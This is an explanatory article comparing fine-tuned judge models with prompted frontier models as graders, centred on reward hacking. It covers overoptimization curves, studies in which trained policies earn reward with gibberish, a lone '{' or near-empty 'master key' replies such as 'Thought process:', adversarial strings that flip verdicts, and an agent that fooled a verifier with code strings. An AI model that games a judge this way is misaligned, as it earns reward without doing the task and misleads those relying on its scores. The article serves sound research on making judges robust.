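# Fine-tuned judge models and prompted frontier models as scorers: which is harder to exploit

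## What the two kinds of judge are and how optimization strains a score

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges when no simple program can check an answer, such as a chat reply, an essay, or a mathematical result that can be written in many forms. Human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on open-ended questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then among the most capable general-purpose models, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

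A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that scores outputs using only written instructions. A fine-tuned judge is a model, usually a smaller one, that has been trained further on examples of evaluation. Developers can use either kind to measure results once, at the end of a project, or as the target of an optimization loop, which repeatedly produces outputs and keeps or reinforces those that score well. The loop creates a risk of exploitation, also called reward hacking, in which the judge's score rises without a matching rise in the gold standard, a stricter measure hidden from the optimizer.

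### Judging one answer or two

In an arithmetic problem that Zheng and colleagues used, Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The task is to work out how much he spends.

In pointwise judging, the judge sees the question and a single answer and returns a score. Zheng and colleagues wrote a template for this case that instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. For example, a good judge would give a low rating to the answer "$295" when the correct total is $280.

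In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Benjamin question in this format. One answer was $115 and the other $295, both wrong, and GPT-4 called the second one accurate. Its explanation listed the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the question without the candidate answers, it got $280, the correct answer.

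Pointwise scores can miss small differences between good answers. Pairwise verdicts can depend on which answer comes first, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

### Instructions in a prompt, or examples in the weights

A prompted judge needs a role, a list of criteria and an output format. In their pairwise template, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also tell it not to favour an answer for its position or length, and to end with a letter in a fixed format that a script can read. Such prompts have changed little since, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes templates with much the same structure.

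A reference answer is optional. For mathematics it works as an answer key. For open-ended tasks it can be a benchmark of quality, as in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025), whose prompt presents the reference as one example of an answer worth 4 out of 5. These choices affect the judge's accuracy. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt, 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself first, and 3 when the prompt included a reference answer.

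*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes how fine-tuned judges are usually built. Developers collect instructions, gather responses from various models, and label each response with a verdict from GPT-4 or a human. They put the instruction, response and verdict into a fixed template, pairwise or pointwise, and train an open model to produce the verdict, sometimes with an explanation, from the instruction and response. Much of the standard of judgment is then in the model's weights, so changing it may take new training data, whereas the owner of a prompted judge can at least try editing a sentence in the prompt.

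*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example of the verdicts such a judge trains on. A band made two albums, and the question is how many it would have made if it had added two more. One answer is "4", and the other breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The sample verdict gives the correct answer 10 and the fragment 1, while ROUGE-1, a word-overlap metric, gives them 0.00 and 0.30.

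Published comparisons usually set a fine-tuned judge such as JudgeLM, which has between 7 and 33 billion parameters, against GPT-4 or another much larger model. If one is easier to fool, the cause could be the fine-tuning or the difference in size. A cleaner comparison uses the same model before and after fine-tuning. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Accuracy to Robustness* with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that they trained to check mathematical answers.

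### Text before the verdict

A generative judge writes text, often reasoning, before its verdict, while a discriminative judge gives the verdict directly. The templates of Zheng and colleagues make GPT-4 a generative judge because they require the explanation first. xVerify, a fine-tuned model that checks answers against a reference, is discriminative because it writes nothing before its decision. JudgeLM gives its scores first and its reasons afterwards, if the user wants them, so it is also discriminative by this definition, even though it can write prose.

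Terminology varies between papers. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "discriminative" only for classifiers that map an instruction and a response to a single number. Most reward models, which developers train to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, have this design.

This distinction is separate from the one between prompted and fine-tuned judges. Some fine-tuned judges give reasoning and others don't, and a prompted model can do either.

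### The loops that climb a score

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to optimize against a judge. A model writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change, so nothing carries over to the next prompt.

Prompt search varies the instructions given to the answering model. In each round, a search procedure runs the model on a set of tasks with new wordings, often proposed by a language model, and carries the best-scoring wordings into the next round. Program search does the same with code, and the judge scores either the code or its output. In both cases, a trick that raises the judge's score can persist from round to round as a phrase in a prompt or a few lines in a program.

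Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the answering model, called the policy, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. A flaw that the judge overrates can therefore start to appear regularly across all prompts, whereas in best-of-n it has to appear by chance among the n samples each time.

Several of the reinforcement-learning experiments on judges use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, 64 of them in that paper, and the judge scores each. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every answer:

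A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose a judge that outputs only 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong) accepts one answer out of four. The mean is 0.25, the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the other three get about −0.58 each. If the accepted answer is nonsense that fooled the judge, the update reinforces it as strongly as it would a correct proof, so a judge that is lenient towards one particular kind of bad answer trains the policy to produce it. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the group provides no training signal from the reward. A judge that is equally lenient towards everything therefore wastes computation.

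GRPO is also why many experiments use pointwise judges. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 verdicts, while scoring each answer separately takes eight. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained their policies with groups of eight and for this reason worked mainly with pointwise scores from 0 to 9.

### Why a loop is harder on a judge than a test

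Researchers usually measure a judge's static accuracy, which is its agreement with the correct labels on a fixed test set. This measure counts overrating and underrating equally, and a rare error barely changes it. An optimization loop, however, drops the answers the judge underrates and keeps the ones it overrates, which then shape the next round of answers in every loop except best-of-n. The loop therefore ends up searching for outputs the judge overrates, even if no one intended it to. How quickly it finds them depends on both how often the policy produces a flawed pattern and how often the judge accepts it.

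In their verifier study, Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on maths problems and used their fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter generative judge to review the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. After about 450 iterations the training reward rose sharply, while the reward that GPT-4o assigned to the same policy's answers fell steeply towards the end of training. In most of the successful exploits, the judge marked as correct either long stretches of gibberish or a single character such as "{", which a test set of sincere attempts at maths problems would be unlikely to contain.

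A judge's score tends to overstate the quality of the highest-scoring answers even when its errors are purely random. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Picking high scorers then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is expected to be only 1 point above the mean in true quality. Expected quality still rises with the score, so a fall in true quality must have another cause.

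### The rise and fall of the gold score

In practice it does fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work on judges starts from their design. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies from the GPT-3 family using only the proxy scores, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning.

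The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, peaked, and then declined. Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's. The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how fast they erode. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

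Larger proxies had smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. More training data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A penalty on moving away from the starting policy, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They attribute the decline mainly to outputs drifting away from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length, and the optimizer will keep lengthening answers well after the extra length stops helping. They did not expect a policy to manipulate the proxy deliberately, because their models were too weak to do so, and they caution against extrapolating the curves to models capable of it.

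These results are limited evidence for choosing between judges, because all the proxies were discriminative reward models trained on comparisons, none was a prompted judge, and the gold standard was itself a model. But the pattern has appeared in other studies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Liu and colleagues saw the same divergence with fine-tuned Qwen3 judges of up to 14 billion parameters that score without reasoning. Rewards from the judge used in training kept rising, while rewards from the gold standard, the open model gpt-oss-120b, began to fall.

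*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Exploitation is a broader term that also covers cases where a policy's judge score doubles while its gold score stays flat.

### Three things "robust" can mean

Researchers call a judge robust on the strength of quite different tests, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

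One kind of test checks whether superficial features such as length, fluency or format sway a judge. The experimenter changes these features, keeps the substance the same, and checks whether the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each list with rephrased copies of its own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2. These models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Zhou and colleagues illustrate a different weakness with the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9, backed by a citation to an impressive-sounding book. They count a judge as biased if the citation persuades it, and distinguish this from error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see that an answer is wrong.

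Plain error matters more for accuracy on unfamiliar outputs. When a judge meets answers from a new model, in a new subject, or in a format its developers never tried, its verdicts may get worse without favouring any particular style. Zhu and colleagues found that judges they had fine-tuned without reference answers performed poorly when given one, and that judges fine-tuned with references performed poorly without them. The answers had not become more appealing, but the input no longer resembled the training data.

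A judge's resistance to a loop that searches for its errors bears most directly on exploitation, and measuring it requires an actual optimizer. A judge could pass every test of superficial features such as length, fluency and authority and still accept the lone bracket, which has none of them. A judge can also fail a probe without being exploited in training. Huang and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, before any fine-tuning, accepted empty symbols as correct answers 23.6% of the time. Yet no reward hacking appeared when the same model served as the judge in reinforcement learning, behind the same rule-based checker. They guess that the policy was not strong enough to find the weakness.

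## The case for fine-tuned judges

Someone who favours fine-tuned judges would see that 23.6% as a fault that can be fixed. The developers can collect empty answers, label them wrong and retrain the judge. They can then freeze the weights, so that the same judge scores every step of a training run, and publish them for others to examine. Because the judge is small, calling it hundreds of thousands of times is also practical. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 papers, expresses a mild form of this view, describing general models as more flexible and fine-tuned ones as more reliable in specific domains.

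Only the argument about repair is specific to fine-tuning. A developer can also get a stable judge by freezing an open general model and prompting it, and low cost comes mostly from small size. So the case for fine-tuning depends mainly on whether the extra training removes weaknesses that a small, prompted general model would keep.

### Cost and fixed weights

Concerns about cost and stability explain why researchers began building these judges. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) objected to using GPT-4 as a standard judge on both grounds. OpenAI could update the model at any time, so later researchers might be unable to reproduce earlier scores. The company also disclosed little about how the model worked. Grading four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000. If that means sixteen models, each of the 16,000 verdicts could cost at least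 12.5 cents.

Reinforcement learning needs many more verdicts than that. In one training run from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the policy generated four answers to each of up to 30,000 prompts, which required up to 120,000 verdicts. At 12.5 cents each, that many verdicts would have cost $15,000 for one small experiment. The 12.5-cent rate is a 2023 price for long verdicts with written feedback, so the number of calls is a better guide than the dollar figure.

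For comparison, Zhu and colleagues timed the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. When it gave only scores, it compared 5,000 pairs of answers in 3 minutes. At that speed, 120,000 comparisons would take a little over an hour. When it also wrote out its reasons, the same 5,000 pairs took 50 minutes, so a fine-tuned judge that explains its scores loses much of its speed advantage.

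Fixed, public weights help outsiders test a judge. One group, described below, downloaded a published judge and attacked it with patterns its developers had never tried. Public weights also help attackers, who can use them to compute gradients that show how to change a text to raise its score. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) did this to process reward models, which are trained to score a solution step by step, and raised the scores of invalid solutions. Access to gradients matters more for deliberate attacks than for accidental exploitation, because a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning receives only the scores.

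### JudgeLM and the repair of position bias

JudgeLM is the clearest early example of developers identifying a fault and changing the training data to fix it. Zhu and colleagues took 105,000 tasks from four public instruction datasets, collected answers from eleven open models, and randomly chose two answers for each task. GPT-4 scored each pair and gave reasons, once with a reference answer and once without. The researchers then fine-tuned three sizes of Vicuna, an open family of chat models, on 100,000 of the tasks and kept the other 5,000 for validation.

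JudgeLM learned the output format in training, among other things. The original Vicuna-13B failed to produce even a pair of scores on 77% of the validation questions, while JudgeLM produced a pair every time.

Like GPT-4, the early JudgeLM tended to favour whichever answer came first. Zhu and colleagues measured this by swapping the two answers and checking whether the verdict changed. In a 7-billion-parameter version trained on 3,500 examples, 19.8% of verdicts changed in favour of the first position and 6.7% in favour of the second. To teach the judge to ignore position, they added copies of the training examples with the answers and their scores in the opposite order, a method called swap augmentation. The share of verdicts favouring the first position fell to 15.3%, and the share unchanged by a swap rose from 73.5% to 78.9%.

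Swap augmentation only partly fixed the problem, and more data and a bigger model helped more. Without swap augmentation, increasing the number of examples from 3,500 to 100,000 cut the first-position figure to 12.3%. Going from 7 to 33 billion parameters with the original 3,500 examples cut it to 9.3%, and doing both cut it to 6.9%.

When a judge trained without reference answers was given one, its bias towards the first answer jumped to 29.4%. The unfamiliar format seems to have made the judge rely on position again. To fix this, Zhu and colleagues first trained the judge with references, which raised its agreement with GPT-4 from 75.9% to 80.2% when references were present. They then removed the reference from a random share of the training examples. The resulting judge could handle both formats, with 80.4% agreement when given a reference and 76.9% without one.

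The finished 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 about 89% of the time without references. Zhu and colleagues say that JudgeLM's agreement exceeds 90% and compare this favourably with the 82% agreement between humans on MT-Bench. The comparison is weak because JudgeLM learned from GPT-4, so the 90% figure measures how well it copied GPT-4. The PandaLM test set is a better test because it has human labels and about half its tasks belong to categories missing from JudgeLM's own benchmark. JudgeLM-33B agreed with the human labels 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This is evidence that a fine-tuned judge can outperform the model it learned from, though both JudgeLM and Prometheus did worse on some tests that other researchers chose.

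### Prometheus and written rubrics

JudgeLM applies one general notion of a good answer. Kim and colleagues wanted an open judge that could apply any criterion a user wrote down, such as whether an answer is playful or whether a child could read it. They built the training set as follows:

1. The researchers wrote 50 scoring rubrics, each with a criterion and a description of what earns every score from 1 to 5.
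2. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,000 rubrics.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 matching instructions, 20,000 in all.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote a reference answer that deserved a 5, then five more answers, one for each score, with feedback to justify the score.

Prometheus is a generative judge that reads the instruction, the answer, the rubric and the reference, then writes feedback followed by a score. It was fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from Llama-2-Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

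The design is meant to prevent some biases. Each score appears exactly 20,000 times, so the judge can't do well by favouring a particular number. The researchers also kept lengths similar across the five scores so that the judge would not learn to use length as a shortcut. Preventing a bias this way takes less work than finding it later and training it out, but it only works for features the developers think of.

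On 45 rubrics, the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus had a correlation of 0.897 with human raters, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With so few rubrics, Prometheus's lead over GPT-4 means very little, but its lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo is large.

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, added pairwise judging. They already had five answers with known scores for every instruction, which gives ten possible pairs, or 200,000 in total. The higher-scoring answer in each pair automatically became the winner. GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two. The researchers then trained one copy of a base model on the pointwise data and another on the pairwise data, and merged them. In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

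θ_final = α × θ_pointwise + (1 − α) × θ_pairwise

Here θ stands for a model's weights and α sets how much the pointwise judge contributes. The final models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which did best of the merging methods Kim and colleagues tried. They report that a merged judge beat judges trained on one format and judges trained on both formats together.

Their results also show a clear improvement from fine-tuning at nearly constant model size. On FLASK, a benchmark with human scores, a prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct had a correlation of 0.377 with the human raters. Prometheus 2, built on Mistral-7B, reached 0.545, close to the 0.573 of the much larger Claude 3 Opus but well short of GPT-4's 0.679. The 7-billion-parameter judge had a higher correlation, 0.882, with GPT-4's scores on Feedback Bench, but that benchmark most resembles its training data, since Kim and colleagues built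 both in the same way.

### Whose verdicts these judges learned

JudgeLM and Prometheus learned mainly from GPT-4 rather than from people. GPT-4's labels for JudgeLM's 100,000 training examples cost about $4,000. The human checking is clearest for JudgeLM's validation set, where the researchers gave their own verdicts before comparing them with GPT-4's. For Prometheus, people worked on the original 50 rubrics, while GPT-4 wrote the instructions, answers and feedback.

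Prometheus reversed the usual order of grading by starting with a score and having GPT-4 write an answer to fit it. An answer with a score of 2 is therefore GPT-4's idea of a poor answer, which may differ from the poor answers that real models give. It probably differs even more from the gibberish and stray brackets that a model learned to produce through reinforcement learning in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

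Zhu and colleagues restrict their dataset to academic research because its labels come from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

With FLAMe, a family of judge models, Google researchers tried to avoid using labels made by other models. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) gathered 5.3 million human judgments from earlier research and excluded datasets with labels from models such as GPT-4. The judgments covered 102 tasks, including choosing between chat answers, rating the coherence of summaries, checking whether a source supports a claim and picking the correct program from a pair. Each dataset had its own conventions, so they spent three to four hours on each, sometimes consulting its creators, and rewrote the examples into one format of instructions, context and verdict. They then trained PaLM-2-24B,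 a 24-billion-parameter Google model, for 30,000 steps, capping the weight of each task so that the biggest datasets would not dominate.

On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, the base model scored 62.9% and FLAMe 86.0%. Another 50 training steps on four sets of preference data raised this to 87.8%, compared with 85.9% for GPT-4 and 84.7% for GPT-4o. On 8 of 12 benchmarks, at least one of three FLAMe versions beat all the proprietary judges. Vu and colleagues also report that FLAMe was less biased than those judges on CoBBLEr, a test of sensitivity to answer order, length and irrelevant context. They attribute this to the variety of human judgments in the training data. That may be right, but FLAMe also had a different base model and a much larger dataset than JudgeLM and Prometheus, so the benefit of human labels is hard to isolate. Vu and colleagues also point out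 that RewardBench has problems with length bias.

Developers can also use labels to train a judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts. This method doesn't require sample feedback for the judge to imitate, but someone or something still has to supply the correct verdicts.

### Ten answers with nothing in them

None of these recipes was designed for an optimizer that produces degenerate outputs. Zhao and colleagues found that problem by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on a broad set of questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a prompted judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and output yes or no. During training, the responses collapsed to under 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, the trained policy output only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses as correct.

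They then tested other judges for the same weakness, using ten responses they call master keys: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the equivalents of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each judge graded each master key as a response to every question in five test sets, three of mathematics and two of more general questions, and any yes was a false positive.

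The table below gives the average false-positive rate across all ten responses and five test sets, and the highest rate for any single response on any single test set.

| Judge | Kind | Average (%) | Highest (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | prompted | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | prompted | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | prompted | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 14.6 | 53.6 |
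| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | prompted | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | prompted | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | prompted | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Omni-Judge | fine-tuned | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier | fine-tuned | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Multi-sub RM | fine-tuned | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-32B | fine-tuned | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Master-RM-7B | fine-tuned | 0.1 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 35.9% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and accepted a colon for 24.4%. (Zhao and colleagues illustrate the 35% figure with a colon, but in their detailed results it is the rate for a blank space.) GPT-4o most often accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step.", for 53.6% of the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet was fairly resistant on GSM8K but accepted a blank space for 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a harder set. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer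 frontier models may do better or worse.

The table shows mixed results for fine-tuning. Omni-Judge and General-Verifier, two specialist judges that existed before this study, were not reliably safer than a prompted frontier model. Omni-Judge's average is about the same as GPT-4o's and worse than o1's, and General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 87.0% of a set of olympiad-style problems.

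Multi-sub RM is a more encouraging example. It is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 160,000 ordinary examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a sincere attempt and a verdict. Its average false-positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the original model. Surprisingly, the training verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which itself accepted the near-empty responses two-thirds of the time. Multi-sub RM did not learn this weakness, presumably because the larger model had labelled real attempts, on which its verdicts were mostly sound. The specialist judges used their own prompt templates while the general ones shared a standard template, so wording may explain some of the difference. Both templates included an instruction to reject unclear or incomplete solutions.

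### Training on openers without solutions

Multi-sub RM still accepted "Thought process:" for about 11% of the questions in NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions. To fix this, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from the model's training data, asked GPT-4o-mini to solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences sound like the start of a solution but contain no answer. A typical one, from a problem about charitable donations, says we need to find the mode, median and average. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original 160,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 32 billion parameters for one pass through the data.

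The resulting models are the Master-RMs in the table. The 7-billion-parameter judge had a false-positive rate of 0.0% for all ten responses on four of the five test sets. On NaturalReasoning it averaged 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for Multi-sub RM. So the earlier, ordinary fine-tuning had already prevented most false positives, and training on the truncated openers removed much of the remainder.

A judge could achieve the same by rejecting every answer. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring each judge's agreement with human verdicts on 500 real attempts, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Master-RM-7B scored 0.90, against 0.91 for Multi-sub RM and 0.80 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the harder version of VerifyBench, a public test of judges with reference answers, Master-RM-7B was correct 84.4% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Multi-sub RM.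 The extra negative examples evidently did not make it much more likely to reject good answers.

Training on known errors has also helped elsewhere. In *CompassVerifier* (2025), adding examples built around earlier failures raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.4%. However, this is accuracy on a fixed test set, and the gain doesn't show that the judge wrongly accepts fewer degenerate answers.

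Hiding the question from a prompted judge is also an alternative to Master-RM, and it needs no training. In the Qwen2.5 family, Zhao and colleagues found the fewest false positives at 0.5 billion parameters, where the judge was almost useless. False positives rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers guess that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare their own solution, rather than the response, with the reference. If so, removing the question from the prompt should help. When they removed it, the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH.

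Deleting the question from the prompt helped much less on NaturalReasoning, where the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge often needs the question there to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. Asking for reasoning and taking a majority of five votes was even less dependable. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Fine-tuning was the only remedy in the study that worked on every test set, although deleting the question worked almost as well for mathematics.

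### Patterns the judge has not seen

Master-RM's resistance extended beyond the exact phrases in its training data, which strengthens the repair argument. Zhao and colleagues kept all ten test responses out of training. The training openers were full English sentences, while the test included punctuation marks and single words in other languages. On NaturalReasoning, for example, a colon fooled Multi-sub RM 11.0% of the time and Master-RM-7B 2.9%.

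Still, the ten responses closely resemble the training examples, since all of them are short and generic and contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues also looked for new ones by searching a collection of 1.5 million sentences and words for entries similar in meaning to the originals. "Let's do this step by step." fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K questions, and "mental process" fooled it on 16.1%. The search shows how easily a weakness can be rediscovered in a prompted judge, but they tested these variants only on GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how Master-RM would have scored them.

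*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) later attacked Master-RM with hundreds of short texts that can flip a judge's verdict from no to yes, some found with Qwen models and others with Llama and Gemma models. Master-RM had seen none of them. Its false-positive rate was roughly 2% to 7% on the Qwen texts, depending on the dataset, and averaged about 1% on the Llama and Gemma texts. These rates are higher than the 0.1% on the original ten responses, though the two studies may not count false positives in quite the same way. They are also far below the rates for prompted models on much simpler attacks. The same study fine-tuned a comparable judge on the Qwen texts, and its false-positive rate on the Llama and Gemma texts was about 0.5%. So the protection extends to new patterns, at least when they are short and contain no attempt at an answer.

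In reinforcement learning, a low false-positive rate makes a judge less rewarding to exploit. A policy that answered every question with a colon would earn an average reward equal to the judge's false-positive rate for colons. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, that would be 0.87 on MATH, more than many policies could earn by trying to solve the problems. With Master-RM-7B, it would be zero. Even at the 7% rate in the later attack, a policy that solves a third of its problems would earn more by trying to solve them. The attack would earn more only on problems that the policy never solves, where rare false positives are the only source of reward.

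This is only a calculation. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against Master-RM, which would have directly tested whether the repair holds. If colons no longer raise the score, an optimizer will shift to other outputs, and it may exploit errors that look nothing like an empty opener.

*Reward Under Attack* gives a reason to take that seriously. Policies trained against its process reward models on competition mathematics problems reached rewards above 0.9 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. About 43% of the gain in reward came from stylistic shortcuts, even though changes of style alone had moved the models' scores by less than 0.1 in the usual static test of superficial features. Training had not protected these models from an optimizer, and the static test had not revealed the weakness. The failure rate may not carry over to Master-RM, because these models have the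 harder job of scoring the steps of a solution without comparing the result with a reference answer.

It also matters which errors a developer repairs. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared patches to verifiers, the programs or models that decide whether an answer is correct. Patches that removed the same number of errors led to policies whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. A patch helps little if it fixes errors that the policy would never have found. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which published flaws a policy exploits when trained with a given judge. Developers could use this kind of test to choose the next round of training data.

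Strict judges can also reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, notes that specialized verifiers are more accurate than general models but miss valid variants of an answer. One trained reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of the wrong responses in a calibration test and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Such a judge would be hard to exploit but would withhold the reward from much good work. Master-RM's agreement with human verdicts suggests that it avoided this problem, but developers who keep adding negative examples after each new exploit could make their judges too strict.

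Retraining a judge is not always the quickest way to fix an exploit. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents whose developers also used its verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning. The agent learned to put increasingly complex strings of code into its actions, which caused the language-model judge inside the verifier to wrongly accept them. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a style check that applied to every task.

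## The case for prompted frontier models

Each repair described so far began after someone noticed a fault. Supporters of prompted frontier models argue that a general model needs fewer of these repairs because it judges by the instructions it reads. When told to check whether an answer is correct, a capable model should reject a stray bracket even if no one has labelled one for it. In their view, fine-tuning produces a single-task classifier that maps input features to labels and works only while new inputs resemble the training data.

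*Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 paper on judging websites, points out that using an off-the-shelf model avoids custom training, which many teams lack the data or computing power to do. It adds that a reward model trained on enough examples from the right domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

In the master-key results, GPT-4o sometimes accepted near-empty answers despite an instruction to reject incomplete ones. A model can understand an instruction and still fail to apply it to an unusual input. The case for prompted frontier models therefore depends on evidence that they handle changes in the task, criterion or answer style better than fine-tuned judges do.

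Most of that evidence comes from the 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues asked whether fine-tuned judges can replace GPT-4. (They are a different group from the one that studied verifiers for mathematics.)

### Judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues tested JudgeLM-7B, Prometheus-13B, PandaLM-7B and Auto-J-13B, four published judges whose developers had each reported good results on their own test set. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one, and Auto-J to do both. The researchers ran all four judges, along with GPT-3.5 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4, on all four test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible.

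The first three tests in the table below require a comparison, and the fourth requires a grade. The fourth column gives the correlation with the correct grades.

| Judge | JudgeLM test (%) | PandaLM test (%) | Auto-J test (%) | Prometheus test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
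| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

On their own tests, JudgeLM scores within two points of GPT-4 and Prometheus scores well above GPT-4. Prometheus falls to 24.6% when it has to compare two answers. It reaches 54.2% when it grades each answer separately and the higher grade wins. This closes about half of its gap with GPT-4, so much of the drop came from the comparison format. Ties may explain some of the remaining gap, since two answers will often get the same grade on a five-point scale.

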